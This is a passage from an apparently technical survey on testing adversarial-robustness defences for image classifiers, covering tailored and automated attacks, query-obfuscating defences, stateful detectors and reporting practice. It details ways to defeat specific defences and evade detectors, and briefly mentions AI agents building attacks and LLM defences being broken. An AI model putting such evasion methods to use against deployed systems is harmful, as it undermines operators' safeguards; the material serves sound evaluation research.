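This is the same kind of binary search that label-only attacks use to find a boundary. The tester needs inside knowledge to see which check failed, but doesn't have to differentiate either check. Trying 1,000 evenly spaced values of α was slower and sometimes failed, because the right value could be below 0.0001. A binary search reaches that scale in 14 halvings. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the defence detected none of the altered images.

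A different optimiser also defeated the ensemble diversity defence. Repeating PGD three times left 7% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues then used an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture the model already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original picture, like the Boundary Attack but guided by gradients. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times on the remaining pictures reduced it to zero. PGD searches outwards from the original picture, so the two methods are likely to get stuck in different places.

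Query attacks do not work against every defence whose loss is hard to optimise. The ME-Net paper reported that its defence resisted both SPSA and the Boundary Attack, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that both attacks perform poorly against defences that use randomness. They succeeded with a white-box attack that averaged the gradient over 40 random choices of deleted pixels.

### Why a fixed suite can always miss something

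Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, a model that refuses every picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide would block Square Attack's usual starting pattern, but an attacker could get round it by starting with something else. The same reasoning applies to a set of four attacks and to a tailored attack copied from an earlier paper. Several of the thirteen design teams had made the mistake of copying a tailored attack.

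AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences. On two of those four, including k-winners-take-all, it succeeded only partly, while the tailored attack succeeded completely. Testers also can't apply AutoAttack directly to defences that reject suspicious inputs, because its attacks are designed only to change the label, not to avoid rejection as well.

Experts who tailor an attack to a defence can also miss adversarial examples. On what appears to be ME-Net with adversarial training, Croce and Hein's version of AutoAttack for randomised models left 26.3% accuracy, while the attack designed for that defence left 32%. The two teams may have tested different networks, so this doesn't prove that the general attack was stronger.

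### Dummy classes

A recent type of defence passes AutoAttack because of what AutoAttack counts as success. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that have two outputs for each class, a real one and a dummy. Such a network is trained to label unaltered images of cats "cat" and adversarially altered ones "dummy cat". When the network is used, the defence translates "dummy cat" back to "cat", so either output gives the right answer.

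Suppose an attack changes a picture of a cat until the logits are 2 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 3 for "dog". AutoAttack's goal is to make any other output beat the true class. "Dummy cat" does, so the attack appears to have succeeded, but the defence still answers "cat". Writing y for the true class and K for the number of real classes, the condition for actually fooling the defence is

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) \;<\; \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i$$

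In the example, the left side is 5 and the right side is 3, so the attack has not yet succeeded. But the easiest way to lower the score of "cat" relative to the other outputs is to raise "dummy cat", which training has encouraged the network to do. All four attacks in AutoAttack have this problem. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, but that doesn't help because its objective is still the wrong one.

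Yu and colleagues' attack, DAWA, pushes down both safe outputs at once. Its loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for each output, computed on rescaled logits to avoid numerical trouble:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}(y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

The weight α shifts effort towards whichever safe output is currently higher. The constant c sets how sharp the shift is, and a value of about 2 worked best on one of the defences. With c at 2, α would be about 0.002 in the cat example, and nearly all the effort would go into lowering "dummy cat". If the two logits differed by only 0.5, the weights would be about 0.27 and 0.73.

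Yu and colleagues tested three versions of the defence at ε = 8/255, each combined with a different kind of adversarial training. The last column gives results for a longer attack that also targets particular wrong classes.

| Training method and dataset | Unaltered | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
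| Consistency, CIFAR-10 | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| PGD, CIFAR-100 | 70.71% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| MART, CIFAR-100 | 56.73% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| Consistency, CIFAR-100 | 72.29% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

On the first defence, DAWA did better than the whole of AutoAttack after three steps. A chart in the same paper gives somewhat different figures for what seems to be this defence, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer attack, but the gap is about 30 points either way. At 29.52%, the network is less robust than Mądry and colleagues' original adversarially trained one, which has 44.04% under AutoAttack. (The two networks have different designs, so the comparison is rough.)

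A simpler repair would be to replace each pair of outputs with the higher of the two and attack the resulting ten scores. This would follow Tramèr and colleagues' advice to attack the full defence wherever possible. A label-only attack would avoid the trap without any knowledge of the dummy classes, because it uses only the translated answer. The defence returns "cat" for both "cat" and "dummy cat", so the attack would keep searching until the label changed. Yu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include such an attack.

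### Comparability against depth

Tailored attacks have broken defences that AutoAttack could not, but their results are hard to compare. If one team spends a month attacking defence P and a weekend attacking defence Q, a higher accuracy for Q may only reflect the smaller effort. The result also depends on who runs the attack. Designers have little reason to want their own defence to fail, and the thirteen defences show how often they stop testing too early. A fixed suite applies the same attacks to every model, whoever runs it.

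Outsiders also find it difficult to decide when to stop attacking a defence. Tramèr and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy of asymmetrical adversarial training to zero. They argued that their figures were still close to the truth because the defence was simple and gave no reason to suspect gradient masking, and because doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. They acknowledged that this conclusion was a judgement.

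Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimal test and say that it isn't the ultimate attack. Tramèr and colleagues want defence papers to concentrate on tailored attacks, but still to report the others in an appendix. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how far to trust an AutoAttack figure that nobody has followed up. That figure is probably close to the true robust accuracy of a plain adversarially trained network, but it is only a starting point for evaluating a defence with a new mechanism, such as an extra output, a detector or a cleaning step.

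Defences for language models have the same problem. In 2025, researchers used tailored attacks to defeat twelve of them, although attack success rates near zero had been reported for most.

### Automating the search for an attack

If a program could design the attack, a tester might get some of the depth of a tailored test without needing an expert for every defence. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, noticed that experts keep reusing the same parts. They collected these parts into a library of attacks (NES and Square Attack among them), losses, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack. Their program, A³, then searches for a good combination:

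1. Try removing layers, or replacing their gradients with smooth approximations, and keep the version of the network on which Auto-PGD works best.
2. Try many combinations of attack, settings and loss on a small sample of pictures.
3. Keep the best quarter, double the sample and test again, until one attack is left.
4. Set aside the pictures that this attack breaks, and search for another attack on the rest.

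The program uses the changed network only to generate images and always tests them on the real defence. The library includes old and weak attacks because a detector trained to detect strong attacks may miss a weak one.

A³ found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences, and did about as well or slightly better on the others. But it can only recombine what is in its library. Yao and colleagues thought that automated methods at the time could not invent a truly new attack.

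In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automated the design of the suite instead. Their program starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the one that fools the model on the most additional pictures per step of computation. An attack that fools it on 30 new pictures in 10 steps would be added before one that fools it on 40 in 50 steps. They proved that this rule achieves at least 63% of the best success rate possible with the same number of steps, though the guarantee holds only for the model and pictures used to build the suite.

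They built one suite for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, using a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model for each, and ran them unchanged on 45 leading models from RobustBench. For 29 of these models, the suites gave a lower accuracy than any previously reported. AutoAttack can therefore overestimate accuracy under attack, even for the kind of model it suits best.

More recent work gives the whole job to a language model. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 working implementations of published image defences, plus 24 that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises. An AI agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and it succeeds if it brings accuracy below half of its original level. The agent works in four stages, and the best model in the first version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far on the 51 published defences:

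| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Get the defence to run correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 |

The agent never repaired an obfuscated gradient. In one case it gave the problematic step a made-up gradient that summed the pixels, which made the step technically differentiable but gave the attack no useful direction. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library.

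For 20 of the defences, the agent had a running model but failed to break it. A query attack needs little more than that, so it would have been an obvious attack to try. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that attacks without gradients can break many of the defences, but they list this as a weakness of the benchmark because they wanted to measure skill at white-box attacks.

In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported considerably better results. Their best combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published defences and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%, though the two did almost equally well on the exercises. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones would very likely do better.

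*Claudini* (2026) gives evidence that AI agents can now do what Yao and colleagues thought out of reach. It reports that agents invented attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods, and it proposes making this kind of automated research the minimum standard for testing a defence.

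## Defences designed to resist querying, and how they are tested

Query attacks are a way of checking other tests, but they are also a real threat to a company that sells access to a model. The company can keep the weights on its own servers, but it has to answer its customers' queries. It can change the answers to mislead an attacker's search, or monitor the queries for signs of an attack. These defences usually leave the model's adversarial examples in place and only make them harder to find by querying.

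### Adding noise, and what it costs to average it out

The simplest way to disturb a search is to add random noise to each picture before the model classifies it, or to the scores afterwards. An attacker who changes a few pixels can't tell whether the change or the noise moved the score.

The attacker can repeat each query and average the answers. Suppose that a change to the picture lowers the margin (the correct class's lead over the runner-up) by Δ, and that the noise in each reported margin has a standard deviation of σ. If the attacker queries the old and the new picture n times each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For the change to stand out by two standard errors, the attacker needs

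$$n = 2\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

queries per picture. With Δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.05, that makes 200. If the noise follows a normal distribution, an attacker who queries each picture once will misjudge the direction of the change 44% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. With 20 queries per picture the error rate is 26%, and with 200 it is about 2%.

The number of queries needed depends on the square of Δ, so a change of 0.1 needs only two queries per picture. Noise therefore works best against attacks that take many tiny steps, and much less well against attacks that change a large square of the picture and move the score a lot in one step.

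This arithmetic helps explain why query attacks can make randomised defences look much more robust than they are. The randomised ensemble that Croce and Hein attacked kept 78.61% accuracy under Square Attack, even when the attack averaged 20 answers, but only 45.56% under the full AutoAttack. At the noise level in the example, an attacker averaging 20 answers could detect only changes of about 0.03 or more, though the ensemble's own noise may have been larger or smaller. A tester who relied on Square Attack would have overstated the robust accuracy by at least 33 points.

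In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues found a similar gap for a random self-ensemble, a network that adds noise to its layers and averages its predictions. They compared it with an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and allowed each query attack 20,000 queries per picture.

| Attack | Adversarially trained network | Random self-ensemble |
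|---|---|---|
| NES (queries) | 65.5% | 79.7% |
| SPSA (queries) | 61.1% | 78.7% |
| NATTACK (queries) | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Repeated FGSM on a substitute (transfer) | 70.2% | 60.0% |
| Repeated FGSM on the network itself (white-box) | 48.3% | 23.5% |

The white-box attack, which used averaged gradients, shows that the random self-ensemble is much the worse defence, although it looks like the better one under NES and SPSA. NATTACK learns a distribution of changes likely to fool the model instead of estimating a slope at one point, and this probably lets some of the noise cancel. The transfer attack, which never queried the ensemble while searching, also did far better than NES.

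Dong and colleagues call randomised defences "quite resistant" to query attacks and also count them among defences that researchers have already broken. The table is consistent with both descriptions. Dong and colleagues suggest developing query attacks that cope better with randomness, which would be the natural way to test how much of the resistance is real.

### Scores that mislead the search

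Noise also makes a model less accurate for honest users. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, designed a defence that avoids this by leaving the label alone and changing only the scores. The defence, AAA for short, divides the range of possible margins into bands of width τ and reverses the order within each band. In its simplest version, a true margin m appears as

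$$m' = 2\tau\left\lfloor \frac{m}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \tau - m$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1, and a true margin of 1 appears as 5. An attacker who has made real progress, from 5 to 1, sees the margin go up and undoes the change. AAA also corrects the model's confidence. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.52 to 2.46 percentage points, so honest users get slightly better scores than before.

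Chen and colleagues tested AAA on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with six score-based attacks and 2,500 queries per image. The table shows the remaining accuracy.

| Attack | No defence | Noise on inputs | Adversarial training | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 91.05% | 87.02% | 94.84% |
| Square Attack | 0.09% | 49.15% | 67.44% | 80.59% |
| SignHunter | 0.04% | 47.82% | 66.79% | 76.71% |
| SimBA | 3.95% | 64.34% | 75.85% | 83.36% |
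| NES | 12.24% | 68.19% | 81.01% | 85.95% |
| Bandits | 41.03% | 41.65% | 76.25% | 78.36% |
| QueryNet | 0.03% | – | – | 49.63% |

RobustBench lists the undefended network with 0.0% accuracy under attack at the same ε. AAA hardly moves that network's class boundaries, so the defended version has almost the same adversarial examples and a true robust accuracy close to zero. Nearly all of the 80.59% is therefore what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity. The adversarially trained network scores lower under Square Attack but would keep much of its robustness under a white-box attack.

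Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA doesn't protect against white-box, transfer or label-only attacks, and that AutoAttack would overstate its robustness. QueryNet, the attack that did best against AAA, had already reduced accuracy to 50.01% after 100 queries. It trains substitute models on the target's outputs and uses them to guide its queries, which suggests how an attacker might get past AAA.

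An attacker who suspects that the scores run backwards can look for higher margins. Chen and colleagues tried this with Square Attack, which reduced AAA's accuracy after 100 queries from 81.36% to 57.31%. When they replaced the reversed bands with a sine wave, which rises and falls within each band, accuracy under the reversed attack was 76.41%. But 100 queries are too few for such a test. Even the undefended network kept 39.38% accuracy after 100 queries of the ordinary Square Attack, which needed the remaining 2,400 queries to bring it close to zero.

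### Dashed Line Defense

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) reports a different result from a longer test, which attacked both versions of AAA on ImageNet photographs with 2,500 queries and ε = 0.05. The attacker starts by looking for lower margins and switches between lower and higher ones each time progress stops. On one network, this reduced accuracy from 73.4% to 22.2% for the simple version of AAA and from 52.4% to 36.8% for the sine version.

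Their own defence is meant to trap attackers searching in either direction. It also uses bands of width τ, but it has two rules for the margin it shows. If b is the bottom of the band and h is a constant between 0 and 1, the rules are

$$m'_{\text{upper}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(m-b), \qquad m'_{\text{lower}} = b + h\tau - h(m-b)$$

With the recommended τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the lowest band has the rules 1.8 + 0.7m and 1.8 − 0.3m, and the defence switches between them every 0.12 of true margin. Suppose the attacker has a picture with a true margin of 4 and the lower rule applies, so the margin appears as 0.6. The margin of a better picture, with a true margin of 3, appears as 0.9 or 3.9, so an attacker looking for lower margins rejects it. The upper rule traps an attacker looking for higher margins in the same way.

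Fu and colleagues compared four versions of Square Attack on 1,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | Noise on inputs | AAA, simple | AAA, sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverses when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accepts worse pictures half the time | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
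| Accepts worse pictures less and less often | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The Dashed Line Defense paper treats 60.9%, the lowest figure in the last column, as the worst case for its defence. The attack that produced this figure left the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, whereas the standard Square Attack had reduced it to 1.6%. An attack that weak gives very little evidence of how much protection the defence provides. The experiment does show that Dashed Line Defense resists the reversing attack, which breaks AAA.

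None of the four versions uses the defence's own formula. The two rules never overlap within a band, so an attacker can tell which one produced an answer, although Fu and colleagues argue otherwise. In the lowest band, the upper rule gives 1.8 or more and the lower rule gives 1.8 or less. A shown margin of 4.6 must therefore come from the upper rule, which means a true margin of (4.6 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4. A shown margin of 0.6 must come from the lower rule, and (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 is also 4. An attacker who knows τ and h can recover the true margin from every answer without extra queries, and then run the standard attack as if there were no defence. Kerckhoffs' principle requires a test to assume that the attacker knows the design, and a defence shouldn't rely on keeping two fixed constants secret.

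The paper also proves that an attacker with unlimited queries has a small chance of success against a version that picks between the rules at random. For example, if a step can change the true margin by at most 0.5, the bound is 0.5¹¹, or about 1 in 2,000. The proof assumes a starting margin of at least τ, small steps, and an attacker who accepts every step that lowers the shown margin and rejects every step that raises it. These assumptions don't describe real attacks very well, because in the experiment the standard Square Attack succeeded on about 30% of photographs against the random version.

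Fu and colleagues point out that the random version has its own weakness. An attacker can send the same picture until two different answers appear and keep the larger, which always comes from the upper rule. If both answers are equally likely, this takes three queries on average, not the five given in the paper. They recommend the fixed version for this reason.

### Gradient Confusion

AAA and Dashed Line Defense apply the same rule to every picture. The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* instead works out misleading scores for each picture separately. Writing f for the true margin, f̃ for the one shown, and p and p̃ for the true and shown probabilities, it tries to solve

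$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde f(x) \big\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert p - \tilde p \rVert_1 \le 0.5$$

so that the slope an attacker would measure points as far as possible from the true one. The label stays the same. An exact solution is impractical, so the program uses an approximation based on how each logit responds to each pixel. This adds about 15% to the time the model takes to answer.

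On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.05 and 1,000 queries, Square Attack fooled the undefended network on 99.38% of pictures. Its success rate was 80.52% with noise on the inputs, 64.09% with noise on the scores, 43.41% with the sine version of AAA and 30.71% with Gradient Confusion. The attacks that succeeded against Gradient Confusion took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended network. Most attacks either succeeded almost at once or got stuck, so the defence seems to stop attacks more than it slows them down.

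It is less clear why they get stuck. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the slope shown was on average 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. A step 28 degrees off still makes 88% as much progress as a step in the right direction. According to the paper's theory, an angle of that size would make a random search misjudge at least about one small change in six, which should hinder the search but not defeat it.

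The tests with adapted attacks add little. One attack averaged ten answers and succeeded on 24.04% of ImageNet pictures, but averaging doesn't help against a defence that always gives the same answer to the same picture. The other reversed direction when it got stuck and succeeded on 30.12%. The plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.83% with the same type of network, so if all three attacks used the same ℓ∞ limit, both adaptations made the attack weaker.

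Honest users also get less accurate scores. The total change in the probabilities averaged 0.58 on ImageNet, somewhat above the nominal limit of 0.5. The average was 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for adding noise to the inputs. A change of 0.58 could turn "cat 0.90" into "cat 0.61", with the other 0.29 spread over wrong labels.

All three score-changing defences were designed for score-based attacks, and most of the evidence for them comes from Square Attack:

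| Defence | Score-based attacks in the test | Queries per picture | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | Square Attack, SignHunter, SimBA, NES, Bandits, QueryNet | 2,500 | Two versions of Square Attack, with 100 queries |
| Dashed Line Defense | Square Attack | 2,500 | Three versions of Square Attack |
| Gradient Confusion | Square Attack, SignHunter, Bandits, BruSLeAttack | 1,000 | Two versions of Square Attack |

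### Watching for near-duplicates

A query attack sends the model many nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers seldom do. Stateful detection uses this difference by storing earlier queries and flagging new ones that resemble them too closely. The operator can then block the account or investigate. A system that Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed in 2020 compared queries only within each account, so an attacker could evade it by using several accounts.

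Blacklight, which Huiying Li and co-authors published in 2022, compares queries across all accounts. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) describe how it works in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that small changes disappear, and cuts the picture into short stretches of pixels. It turns each stretch into a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the rounded pixels are the same. Then it compares a random selection of these codes with the codes from earlier queries, and flags the picture if enough match.

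The trouble is that some harmless queries are near-duplicates too. A security camera may send thousands of pictures of the same car park. Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on ImageNet models with 100 sequences of each of four kinds, each 50 pictures long, and counted how many sequences it flagged:

| Detector | Attacks | Unrelated pictures | Noisy copies of one picture | Successive camera stills |
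|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, retuned for accuracy | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues' system | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the recommended settings, Blacklight detected every attack but also wrongly flagged nearly every camera as an attacker. Retuning removed these false alarms, but Blacklight then missed more than half of the attacks.

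Lee and colleagues added a second check to distinguish attacks from a camera watching a fixed scene. Their system first collects similar queries, using a looser standard than Blacklight's, and then looks at the model's score for one label over the whole sequence. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the score tends to drift, whereas for the camera it should vary without a pattern. The system uses a standard statistical test for correlation over time to decide whether to raise an alarm. An object slowly approaching a camera might also make the score drift, although none of the 100 sequences of successive stills set off an alarm.

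In tests that hid the first 50 queries of an attack among thousands of ordinary pictures and camera stills, the system found nearly all the attack queries. Its average false-alarm rate was 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight. When attacks are rare, even a 6% rate can mean that most flagged queries are false alarms. With 7,000 ordinary queries and 50 from an attack, there would be about 420 false alarms, or roughly nine out of ten flagged queries.

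The system also needed about 20 queries on average to detect an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Andriushchenko and colleagues' Square Attack fooled an undefended ImageNet network after a median of 11 queries at ε = 0.05. A detector that needs 45 queries would stop slow label-only attacks, but many fast score-based ones would already have succeeded.

Fu and colleagues mention two other detectors from 2025. One, by Shaofei Li and co-authors, analyses where queries come from and how they relate to one another. The other, by Jeonghwan Park and co-authors, analyses how each query differs from the one before.

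### Detectors against attackers who adapt

Early tests of stateful detectors used ordinary query attacks, whose designers had no reason to disguise their queries. In 2023, Ryan Feng and co-authors published OARS, an adaptive attack in which the attacker adjusts the queries based on the detector's reactions. They concluded that stateful defences were not yet secure.

Lee and colleagues ran OARS against Blacklight with up to 50,000 queries per picture. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 35% of pictures when combined with HopSkipJump and on 55% with the Boundary Attack. On CIFAR-10, both combinations failed every time. The researchers also found a way past Blacklight that takes less effort. It exploits the difference between the similarity a detector is meant to recognise and the quick approximation it computes.

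OARS never succeeded against the similarity check in Lee and colleagues' system, on either dataset. But they used only 20 pictures per dataset, and zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. OARS was also designed to attack earlier detectors. Lee and colleagues argue that any attacker would have to distort the pictures too much to be useful. That may be true, but they haven't tested an attack designed for both stages of their system, and Blacklight also looked strong until somebody tried an attack designed for it.

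### Is it worth slowing attackers down?

Chen and colleagues argue that resisting query attacks is a different goal from removing adversarial examples, and a more practical one for a model behind an online service. Real attackers usually lack the model's weights, and Chen and colleagues consider transfer attacks unfeasible and label-only attacks inefficient in the real world. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by several points and requires a great deal of computation, while AAA can be added to a finished model with almost no effect on users.

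The objection to these defences is that the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them another way. Transfer attacks don't query the target during the search, so the defence can't mislead them with its scores or detect them by looking for near-duplicate queries. These attacks are often practical. Papernot and colleagues needed only 800 queries to build substitute models whose adversarial examples fooled Amazon's and Google's digit classifiers most of the time, and they could then attack any number of pictures.

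Label-only attacks limit what score-changing defences can achieve. If a defence never changes the label, a label-only attack works exactly as well as it would on the undefended model, so attackers never need more queries than the best label-only attack uses. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within the usual ℓ2 limit for most images after 5,000 queries. At the 1,800 requests per minute that Google's image service allowed in 2019, that takes less than three minutes. AAA and its successors can therefore raise the number of queries an attacker needs from dozens or hundreds to a few thousand at most.

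Noise that sometimes changes the label can go beyond this limit, because it also disturbs label-only attacks. An attack may still not take long. Square Attack needed 73 queries on average for an undefended ImageNet network. If an attacker had to repeat each query 200 times, the total would be 14,600 queries, which would take about eight minutes per picture at the same rate.

Whether a few minutes matter depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to get one forged document past a filter will hardly notice the delay. A spammer who needs a new adversarial example for every message, and pays for each query, may well give up or look for an easier target. Combining defences should help too, because an attacker who repeats a query 200 times to average out noise is sending the duplicates that a stateful detector looks for. Slowing attackers is a reasonable goal as long as it isn't mistaken for robustness,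 but the papers make the two easy to confuse by reporting "accuracy under attack".

### Fair claims and fair tests

It is fair to claim that a noise defence multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs if the claim states by how much and for which attacks. A fair test lets the attacker average the answers to enough repeated queries to detect the changes that matter, which may take hundreds of repeats rather than 10 or 20. The test should include attacks that estimate gradients, attacks that take large steps, such as Square Attack, and a white-box attack with averaged gradients to show how many adversarial examples remain.

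A reasonable claim for a defence that rewrites the model's scores is that it makes score-based attacks need at least as many queries as label-only ones. The tester should give the attacker the rewriting formula and its constants, and first try to reverse the rewriting. Any adapted attack should also be run on the undefended model, because an attack that fails there can't establish the defence's worst case. The test should include a label-only attack even if the designers make no claim about it, because it measures how many queries an attacker actually needs to find an adversarial example.

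A detector's designers can fairly claim that it catches particular attacks within a certain number of queries, at a stated false-alarm rate on realistic traffic that includes cameras. The test should count how many successful adversarial examples the attacker produces before the detector raises an alarm. The attacker should know how the similarity check works and have an incentive to evade it. For any of these defences, a transfer attack from a well-matched substitute model shows how much an attacker can achieve without using queries to search for adversarial examples.

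## Query budgets, attack settings and reporting

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for testing defences, but warned that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Some useless defences probably satisfy every item, while some of the strongest known defences, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, fail at least one. They included each item because it would have exposed a mistake in several evaluations they knew of, so a tester should know which mistake each item guards against.

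### Stating the rules

A test first specifies what the attacker sees, how far they may change the input and how many queries they may make. Fu and colleagues count a query attack as successful only if it finds an adversarial example within the perturbation limit ε using no more than n queries. Robust accuracy measured with a query attack therefore means little unless n is reported with it.

The budget should be measured in queries, because one step of an attack may take many of them. Square Attack makes one query per step. SPSA with 8,192 directions makes 16,384 queries per step, so a budget of 10,000 is too small for even one step.

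A query budget belongs in the threat model if it reflects a price or rate limit, because these restrict real attackers. If the tester stopped at 5,000 queries only because computing time ran out, the result doesn't show whether the defence would withstand an attacker who makes 50,000.

### Checking that the attack works

A failed attack is evidence for a defence only if the attack works when the defence is absent. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the parts of the model that are supposed to provide security, keeping any other changes the designers made, and attacking the resulting model. If it still looks robust, one of those other changes is probably blocking the attack by accident. If a defence has an adjustable constant, the attack should succeed when the tester sets that constant to make the defence too weak. For a randomised defence, the tester can fix the random choice, check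 that the attack succeeds, and then gradually restore the randomness.

Undefended networks are easy targets. SignHunter failed on at most 1% of pictures in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on three undefended ImageNet networks, but it hardly worked on an MNIST network with masked gradients. The tester should therefore also try the attack on a defence that others have already broken, preferably one that resembles the new defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for new attacks, and suggest building deliberately broken models for the same purpose.

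### Tuning the attack and raising the budget

An attack may need different settings on a defended network than on an undefended one. Square Attack has one main setting, the share of the image that its first squares cover. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 5% on ordinary ImageNet networks under an ℓ∞ limit, 30% against logit pairing and logit squeezing, and 80% against Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. SPSA has many more settings, and Carlini and colleagues warn that these can be difficult to tune.

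Tuning an attack on the test data does no harm if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, because an adversarial example is genuine however the tester found it. This differs from ordinary machine learning, where tuning on the test data is cheating.

The next step is to raise the query budget until the attack's success rate stops rising. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed on more images. At ε = 8/255, they expect white-box attacks to level off within 100 to 1,000 steps. They say black-box attacks often take far more queries, and that more than 100,000 is not unusual. AutoAttack gives Square Attack 5,000 queries, which was too few for the k-winners-take-all defence.

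Square Attack needs a separate run for each query budget, because the schedule for shrinking its squares scales with the budget. The fourth halving comes after query 1,000 in a 10,000-query run, but after query 500 in a 5,000-query run. Stopping the longer run at 5,000 queries would therefore understate what an attacker with that budget could do. A curve that has levelled off also shows only that this particular search has stopped making progress, possibly because it is stuck.

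For transfer attacks, more steps on the substitute can help or hurt. Suya and colleagues aimed for particular wrong labels on an undefended network, and one attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they ran it for longer than usual. Against an adversarially trained network, success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the substitute kept rising. The attacks fooled the substitute almost at once, so testers can't use success there to decide when to stop. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks with momentum, such as MIM, worked best with ten steps and got worse after that, probably because they accumulate too much of the earlier gradients. Changing the step size largely fixed this. A tester can find a good number of steps by saving the images at several points and trying each set on the target.

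### Using different kinds of attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one attack that doesn't use gradients, one label-only attack and one transfer attack. A defence that blocks one of these may not block the others. Adding near-copies of the same attack is much less useful. Repeated FGSM, for example, is PGD without a random start.

Skipping the label-only attack is risky even when the model returns scores, because an attack that uses the scores may be weaker. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a model that reveals only its top label and that label's score, and allowed 100,000 queries to reach a chosen wrong label. Their version beat the existing attack for this setting but mostly did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label, because nobody had yet found a good way to use the score.

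### Reporting curves

A single accuracy figure describes one query budget and one ε, while a curve of accuracy against queries lets readers look up the budget that matters to them. *GRAPE* (2026), which proposes a query-saving search method, justifies reporting success as a curve by noting that time or the price of an API may limit how many queries an attacker can make.

Two other recent papers argue for varying ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that testing at one fixed ε can make a model look robust when the attack has merely failed, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) calls risk assessments incomplete unless they cover several values of ε. In Zheng and colleagues' results on an undefended ImageNet network, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of pictures at ε = 1/255, while at 32/255 every one except NES reached 100%. A comparison at 32/255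 alone would have shown almost no difference between the attacks.

The ranking of the attacks can also change with the perturbation limit. Zheng and colleagues found that four transfer attacks designed to make the image look less like its true class did very well at large limits but weakened more than the others at small limits.

A label-only attack that keeps shrinking its change to the picture gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε in one run. If it ends at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 from four original pictures, accuracy is 100% at ε = 0.1, 50% at 0.5 and 0% at 1.2. An attack with a fixed ε has to run again for each point on the curve, although a binary search over ε for each picture saves some work.

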